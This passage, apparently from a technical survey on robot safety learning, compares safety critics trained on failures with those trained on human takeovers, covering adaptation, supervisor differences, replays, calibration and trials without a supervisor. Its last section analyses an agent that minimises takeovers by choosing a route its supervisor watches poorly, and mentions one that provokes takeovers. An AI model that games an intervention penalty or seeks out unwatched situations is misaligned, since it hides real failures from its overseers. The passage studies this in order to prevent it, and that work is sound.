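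ψᵢ′ = ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ)

Lᵢ is the critic's usual loss on data from environment i, and α is the step size. MESA then adjusts ψ to lower the total loss of the adapted versions, ΣLᵢ(ψᵢ′). A few steps on data from a new environment should turn the resulting ψ into a good critic for that environment, though ψ may not be the best critic for any one environment before those steps. In a new environment, MESA adapts the critic to a small log and then uses the critic with Recovery RL, which keeps updating it. The critic starts out pessimistic because the training logs contain many violations. It becomes less pessimistic as it learns from the new task policy.

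MESA cut violations by up to half in simulated tests, which included runners with a disabled joint and a pole longer than any in training. When a two-legged or four-legged runner lost power in a joint, MESA clearly outperformed a critic trained on all the logs together. In two navigation tasks, the difference between the two was small, probably because the same behaviour remained safe when the dynamics changed.

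MESA still needs failures from the new environment. For the two-legged runner, the adaptation log had 40,000 transitions and about 2,400 violations. Performance held up with a quarter of this log, which would contain about 600 violations if the proportion stayed the same, but it got worse with an eighth. Six hundred falls are easy to collect in simulation but not on a real robot with a broken joint.

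A critic can also be reused under new dynamics without adaptation. Ju and colleagues trained theirs on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes and noisy actions. The robot completed more episodes with the critic's filter than without it, and the advantage under noisy actions was larger on uneven ground. The networks in the critic's ensemble also disagreed more in unfamiliar conditions. In their design, this disagreement lowers the estimated safety, which makes the filter more likely to act, but it also makes the filter's correction smaller.

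A policy that was safe in training may need a new check even if its task stays the same. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained diabetes controllers in simulation with eight safe-learning algorithms. Controllers that met the safety limits in training often broke them with new patients. Adding a filter that uses a learned model to predict each action's effects increased the time blood glucose stayed in the target range, by 13–14% for strong baselines.

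A safety filter can also estimate how the dynamics have changed. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) infers hidden properties such as friction from recent movements and uses them to predict danger. It adapted to unseen dynamics in simulation with only a modest slowdown. One can also transfer a cautious policy instead of a critic. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent started from a policy trained under the wrong dynamics and stayed within its safety limit while learning to balance a pole from camera images. It ended with about twice the original policy's reward.

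These methods all learn from failures or measured safety costs. With a takeover critic, the supervisor may also fail to notice the change. LaND's results on unseen sidewalks suggest that takeover predictions can remain useful in similar surroundings, but HACO's test in a second town measured only how well it drove.

### A new supervisor, or none

Supervisors may intervene at different times even when they watch the same robot. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could intervene once per recording by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to resolve problems on its own.

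A critic trained on the novices' interventions would therefore raise its score earlier than one trained on the experts'. But experience explained only about 7% of the variation in timing, while the choice of recording explained about 30%. Most of the rest was variation within the groups, so replacing one expert with another may also change the timing. The statistical test appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which would make the difference between groups look more certain than it is.

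Earlier interventions weren't more useful. In simulations of what happened next, the robot explored significantly more after interventions by intermediate and experienced operators than it did alone, but not after interventions by novices. Novices were about as confident as experts (7.0 versus 6.8 out of 10 on average), so a designer can't rely on supervisors' confidence to decide whose takeovers to use as labels.

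Trust also varies between people. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) gives each driver a personal trust threshold above which they rely on the automation. At a trust level of 0.6, a driver with a threshold of 0.7 would keep driving manually, while one with a threshold of 0.4 would let the car drive. Instructions and what the supervisor can see can also change when people take over. Waymo told its drivers to take over at any doubt, whereas MILE's users had no such instruction. A person beside the robot may notice a wet floor that a remote operator can't see on camera.

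No published study appears to train a takeover critic with one supervisor and test it with another. The closest is *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026). It used data from the 27 operators to simulate novices and experts, then trained a robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to work. Twenty new people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot. The robot asked for help 10.7 times per ten-minute session, and 63% of its requests led to a useful intervention, compared with 17.0 times and 47% under a fixed rule.

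The system transferred to new people and from simulation to a real robot. However, its labels came from how much new ground the robot covered, with or without help, so it didn't have to predict when someone would choose to take over. Labels based on outcomes may transfer better between supervisors than labels based on their decisions to take over, though this experiment didn't compare the two.

On the platform, the less attentive supervisor in the table at the start of this section takes over in half of the visits to the edge. The robot then falls in 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 8% of episodes that start at near, five times the 1.6% under the original supervisor. If the designer retrains the takeover critic on the new supervisor's log, its score at near falls from 0.488 to 0.36, so it would rate the robot as safer even though the robot falls more often.

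Without a supervisor, there are no takeovers, so the takeover score can only serve as a rough ranking of danger. The naive failure critic is more dangerous to reuse, because its scores are based on rescues that no longer happen.

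## Choosing, combining and testing the two sources

The choice between failures and takeovers depends on whether the robot can fail safely, whether sensors can detect the failures, whether a competent supervisor will be watching anyway, and whether the agent will later run alone.

### Checking the four conditions

If a robot can fall onto a mat or crash in a simulator, its failures provide labels that don't depend on a supervisor's timing. Sensors can label thousands of collisions automatically overnight by detecting when force exceeds a set limit. Other failures, such as driving that frightens pedestrians, need a person to judge them.

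A supervisor who is present anyway can provide takeover labels with little extra effort, but the designer should check that this person can recognise danger and deal with it. The designer can test this by restoring a simulated robot to a moment when it was starting to fail and handing over the controls. When Li and colleagues did this for *FailPoint-X*, their operator completed the task in 88.8% of attempts, so about one rescue in nine failed even though the operator knew that something was going wrong.

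If the agent will later run without human help, the designer needs to know how often it would then fail, which takeover scores alone can't measure.

| Failures can happen safely | Sensors detect them | Competent supervisor present | Agent will run alone | What to train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes or no | Failures |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Failures first, then takeovers as a separate label |
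| Yes | No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Failures that people label, one judgement per episode if necessary |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | No | Takeovers, with new labels when the supervisor changes |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Takeovers, only to rank situations, until other evidence shows the failure risk |
| No | Yes or no | No | Yes or no | Neither; use fixed limits and keep-out areas |

The hardest case is a robot that can't fail safely and has a supervisor now but won't have one later. Its log may contain almost no failures, and the designer can't collect more by letting it fail. Keeping the supervisor is then safer than trusting a low risk score from the critic.

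### When people can only judge whole episodes

A reviewer can often tell that an episode was unsafe without being able to say which step made it so. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, spread such a label over the individual steps. Their method, TraCeS, gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the whole episode is safe:

P(safe) = p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

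Each factor is the estimated probability of safety after the step divided by the probability before it. If the estimate starts at 1 and goes to 0.95, 0.95 and 0.38 over three steps, the factors are 0.95, 1 and 0.4, so the third step gets most of the blame. The program learns the factors by comparing their product with the reviewer's label for each episode.

These factors fit the safety critic's recursion if c = 1 − p at each step, so c can be a fraction. In the example, c is 0.05, 0 and 0.6 at the three steps. With γ = 1, the score at the start is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62, or 1 − 0.38. Low and Kumar instead use the logarithms of the factors as costs and train the policy with a Lagrangian penalty.

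In their 12 simulated tasks, an episode was unsafe if it contained more than 25 bad steps. The program wasn't told which steps were bad or what the limit was, but the trained agents stayed within the limit on average in every task. The blame was usually highest in the five steps just after an episode crossed the limit, so the factors show roughly when the episode became unsafe. The critic still has to trace the danger back to earlier actions.

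A script produced the labels. For the eight tasks in the paper's main table, training used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes per task. At 30 seconds per label, a person would need 23 to 49 hours for each task.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use a simpler rule. An evaluator watches an episode and marks each segment of it as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. A segment can be as long as the whole episode. Every state then inherits its segment's label, and a classifier learns how often each state appears in safe and unsafe segments:

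p_safe = safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances)

The method classifies a state as unsafe if p_safe is below one half. With enough data, it identifies every truly unsafe state, because all segments that contain one are unsafe. But it misclassifies harmless states that mostly appear in unsafe segments. Shorter segments reduce this error but require more labels.

A safety critic can use the same frequencies before they are rounded. Suppose the robot on the platform runs alone for 1,000 episodes from the near state, reaching the edge 400 times and falling 200 times. The near state appears in 1,000 episodes, 200 of them unsafe, so its 1 − p_safe is 0.2. The edge appears in 400, 200 of them unsafe, so its 1 − p_safe is 0.5. Both values are the true risks. This works only if a failure ends the episode and nobody intervenes. If people rescue the robot and the reviewer marks those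 episodes as safe, the estimates are too low, like the naive failure critic's.

Chirra and colleagues also reduce the number of labels needed by showing the evaluator only episodes with enough unfamiliar states. In their comparison, this took about 1,950 queries and worked better than other selection rules that had a budget of 2,000. Here too, a script simulated the evaluator, and real people would make more mistakes.

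### A pipeline that uses both

Where failures can happen safely and a supervisor is available, the designer can combine the two sources in five steps:

1. Pretrain a failure critic on staged or simulated failures.
2. Use its score to call the human.
3. Store each takeover under its own label, separate from failures.
4. Replay a sample of the takeovers in simulation to find out which ones prevented a failure.
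5. Recalibrate the scores with the results, and repeat after every change of policy.

Each step has a precedent, but no published system appears to combine all five. Recovery RL covers the first step and comes close to the second. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that if a good recovery policy is hard to learn, the alarm that triggers it could call a human supervisor instead.

An alarm is useful only if the person has time to respond and isn't called too often. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that check robots' behaviour, describes this as the basic trade-off for any system that requests help. ThriftyDAgger handles it by setting its thresholds to fit a budget of interventions. This limits the supervisor's workload but can't guarantee that the remaining risk is acceptable, because a robot that becomes more dangerous may need help more often than the budget allows.

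Requiring several warnings in a row can prevent needless calls to the operator. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) compare a two-armed robot's planned movements with those in successful recordings of similar scenes. The operator gets control only after several consecutive plans fail the comparison. While the operator works, the robot's policy keeps making plans, and it gets control back when several in a row pass. Tang and Zhi set separate thresholds for the two switches, using successful demonstrations that they kept out of training. Waiting for repeated warnings delays the call, so this approach suits dangers that develop slowly.

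*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends logging what triggered each takeover, the action the robot proposed, the action it carried out and the outcome. An episode that the robot finishes by itself after a rescue should still count as assisted.

The log should also include the reason for each takeover, since people in the *Q-OIL* study often stepped in when the robot stalled. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) distinguishes takeovers that prevent harm from those that expose the robot to rare but useful situations under controlled conditions. A takeover critic trained on both without this distinction would score the practice situations as dangerous.

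Once the critic starts calling the human, the log should also show whether the critic or the human started each takeover. Takeovers the human starts without an alarm are especially valuable because they may reveal dangers the critic missed.

### Replaying takeovers to see which were needed

The replays could follow the method in *SAC-Loco*, by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025). They trained a walking policy that let a simulated four-legged robot yield to pushes and pulls, and a recovery policy for forces that could knock it over. Whenever the walking policy failed, the program stored the robot's states from the previous 150 control steps, or about three seconds. It later put the robot back into each stored state, ran the recovery policy and recorded whether the robot recovered. The safety critic learned to predict this outcome, and the recovery policy took over when the predicted chance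 of recovery fell below 0.9.

The researchers compared the critic with a simple rule that switched policies when the robot's body tilted too fast. With forces up to 300 newtons, both kept the robot walking in more than 99% of disturbances. Between 300 and 600 newtons, the critic succeeded in 90.8% and the rule in 68.4%. The labels evidently helped in hard cases, although a better rule might have narrowed the gap.

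SAC-Loco's critic estimates whether the recovery policy can still save the robot. The designer has to run the agent's own policy from the same state to find out whether a human takeover was needed, and can then run the recovery policy too. If the agent's policy succeeds, the takeover was unnecessary. If it fails but the recovery policy succeeds, the system could have handled the danger without a person. If both fail, the robot needed the human or an earlier warning.

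Outcomes can vary by chance, so each state needs several replays. The share of replays that end in failure can then replace the unknown outcome in the critic's training data. On the platform, this share averages 0.2 for takeovers in the near state and 0.5 for takeovers at the edge. The recursion then gives the near state a score of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the correct risk.

The designer doesn't have to replay every takeover. If the designer picks 50 random takeovers from each of the two states and replays each one once, the estimated risk at near would be 0.2, give or take about 0.05. The sample has to be random within each state, because replaying only the most alarming takeovers would inflate the share that seems necessary. Unusual takeovers are worth replaying too, but in addition to the random sample.

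Unlike censoring, replays can also correct for a supervisor who foresees falls, but only if the simulator contains whatever the supervisor was reacting to. If the real floor was wet and the simulated floor is dry, the replay will wrongly show that the takeover was unnecessary. Exact restoration is easiest when the original run was also a simulation. Li and colleagues restored the layout and physical state of the scene, and rebuilt the gripper controller's internal state from the robot's earlier actions. Waymo's replays of real driving are reliable for only a few seconds. Schwall and colleagues write that Waymo also adds each disengagement to a library of scenarios that it reuses to test later software.

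### Recalibrating after each change

Every new policy changes the scores that the critic should give, so the designer should repeat the replays and recalibrate the threshold before relying on it. Tang and Zhi recompute their thresholds before deploying each new version of their policy. The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold while the system runs, by comparing the critic's successive safety estimates. Its guarantee limits how often the system takes actions that the critic scores as unsafe, so it doesn't cover dangers that the critic fails to detect.

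A policy that learns from rescues can also get worse at its ordinary task, which a test of recoveries alone would miss. In *FailPoint-X*, a robot policy trained to copy human rescues had a recovery rate 29.4 percentage points higher than one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But its success rate when it started the task normally fell by 30.0 points from its level before the training. Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training reduced this loss to 16.5 points.

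### Testing on failures and near misses

The test set should contain failures from runs not used in training. Li and colleagues assigned separate random seeds to training and testing before they collected any failures. They also marked an interval for the start of each failure, usually half a second to two seconds long, from the earliest moment it could have begun to the moment it had certainly happened. They used these intervals to test recovery, but a designer could also use them to check whether a critic's score rises in time.

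Takeovers can't replace failures in this test, because they show only where the operator chose to step in.

The number of test failures limits how low a miss rate the designer can promise. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold from the scores of n dangerous actions kept out of training. To miss at most a share δ of dangerous actions, the designer blocks any action that scores at or above the kth lowest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Mootz and colleagues had 598 examples and chose δ = 0.02, so their threshold was the 11th lowest score.

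Since k must be at least 1, a 2% limit needs at least 49 examples, a 1% limit needs 99 and a 0.1% limit needs 999. The guarantee holds only on average, and only if new dangers resemble those in the test set.

Near misses can show whether the critic gives high enough risk scores to dangerous scenes that ended without a crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) counts a simulated drive as a near-crash if the car avoids a collision but its time to collision falls to 0.5 seconds or less. The designer can rerun such a scene with small changes in speed and timing. If 30 of 100 reruns end in a crash, the critic should give the original scene a score of about 0.3, even though that drive ended safely.

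### Checking regions and needless blocking

A critic can be accurate on average but dangerously wrong in one kind of situation. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that designers often use learned safety critics whose scores don't match real probabilities, and that the resulting systems tend to be too cautious. An overall accuracy check can hide both problems, so the designer should compare scores with outcomes separately for each kind of hazard and each part of the workspace.

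In an example from Mootz and colleagues, a planner steered a simulated ball through a maze with one block, whose position changed between episodes. The camera showed the block, but the ball's motion sensors couldn't detect it. The researchers tested three critics, each with its threshold set to miss about 2% of dangerous actions. The table shows how the critics did on recorded actions and when they controlled the ball.

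| What the critic reads | Dangerous actions missed | Missed when the block was the danger | Safe actions blocked | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world model's summary of the scene | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels added to the world model's training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

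All three critics look equally safe on the overall measure, but the first misses about one in seven dangers that the block causes. Its world model had learned to predict movement and dropped the block from its summary. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. In each pair, the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first critic made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, while the third separated 86% of the pairs correctly. Such pairs are a useful test whenever a critic might be missing something important.

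The table also shows the harm done by needless blocking. Without any critic, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the third critic, it reached as many goals and collided in only 7% of episodes. With the other two critics, only 4% and 1% of episodes ended in a collision, but partly because these critics often stopped the ball altogether. In these runs the third critic used a slightly different classifier, which blocked 19% of safe actions instead of 16%. The results come from a single simulated maze.

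A designer should measure interruptions per hour as well as the percentage of normal frames falsely flagged. Sa and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5% of normal frames, which at two checks a second is six flagged checks per minute of normal work. They counted an alert only when consecutive checks agreed, which should reduce the number of interruptions.

### Measuring warning time

A correct alarm doesn't help if it comes too late. In *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025), where a program can correct a human driver, 7% of simulated runs still failed. The most common cause was late triggering on sharp bends, where the risk score crossed the threshold only after the car could no longer recover.

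The designer should therefore compare the length of each warning with the time needed to respond. A recovery policy can react almost at once, but a person has to take control and then steer or brake. Sa and colleagues' better detector gave a median warning of 2.4 seconds, but half of its warnings were shorter, and some may have been too short for a person to respond. Replays like SAC-Loco's can show the latest state from which recovery still works, and only alarms before that point should count as successes.

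### A trial without the supervisor

No test on a supervised log can fully replace a trial in which the agent works alone. The trial should start in simulation or somewhere failures do little damage. Anyone present for emergencies should intervene only to protect people or expensive equipment, and the trial report should count these interventions separately.

Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If the robot completes 300 episodes without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Between January 2019 and September 2020, Waymo's cars drove 65,000 miles around Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel and had one collision. Those miles alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 86 collisions per million miles, so Waymo also needed the evidence from its 6.1 million supervised miles.

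### When the agent avoids takeovers instead of danger

The HACO agent without a takeover penalty learned to provoke takeovers. An agent with such a penalty can make the opposite mistake and go where nobody is likely to intervene. For example, a delivery robot might choose a route its supervisor sees poorly over one the supervisor sees well.

| Average per trip | Watched route | Poorly watched route |
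|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Failures with the supervisor present | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Failures without the supervisor | 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.12 |

The last entry is a range because the takeovers on the poorly watched route may have prevented anywhere from 0 to 0.02 failures per trip. Without a supervisor, this route is therefore at least five times as dangerous as the other.

An agent that minimises takeovers chooses the poorly watched route, because its takeover figure is 0.02 and the watched route's is 0.30. Counting each takeover as a failure doesn't change the choice, because the totals are then 0.12 for the poorly watched route and 0.302 for the watched one. *Physical AI* warns more generally that fewer interventions aren't an improvement if failures increase.

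The designer can instead give each failure a weight w and minimise takeovers + w × failures. The agent then prefers the watched route if

0.30 + 0.002w < 0.02 + 0.10w

which means that w must be greater than 0.28/0.098, or about 2.9. This number depends on the supervisor. If a more nervous person took over 0.60 times per trip on the watched route and the failures stayed the same, w would have to be greater than about 5.9.

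Replays remove the need to choose a weight. On the watched route, takeovers prevent 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.018 failures per trip, so only 6% of them were necessary. If the designer counts only the necessary takeovers and the failures that happened, the total is 0.02 for the watched route and at least 0.10 for the other route, so the agent chooses correctly.

Both corrections require someone or something to detect the failures on the poorly watched route. If the log recorded only 0.001 failures per trip there instead of 0.10, that route would seem better on both measures, and no weight could reverse the choice. The designer therefore needs a way to count failures that doesn't depend on the supervisor, such as collision sensors or an inspection of the robot after each trip.
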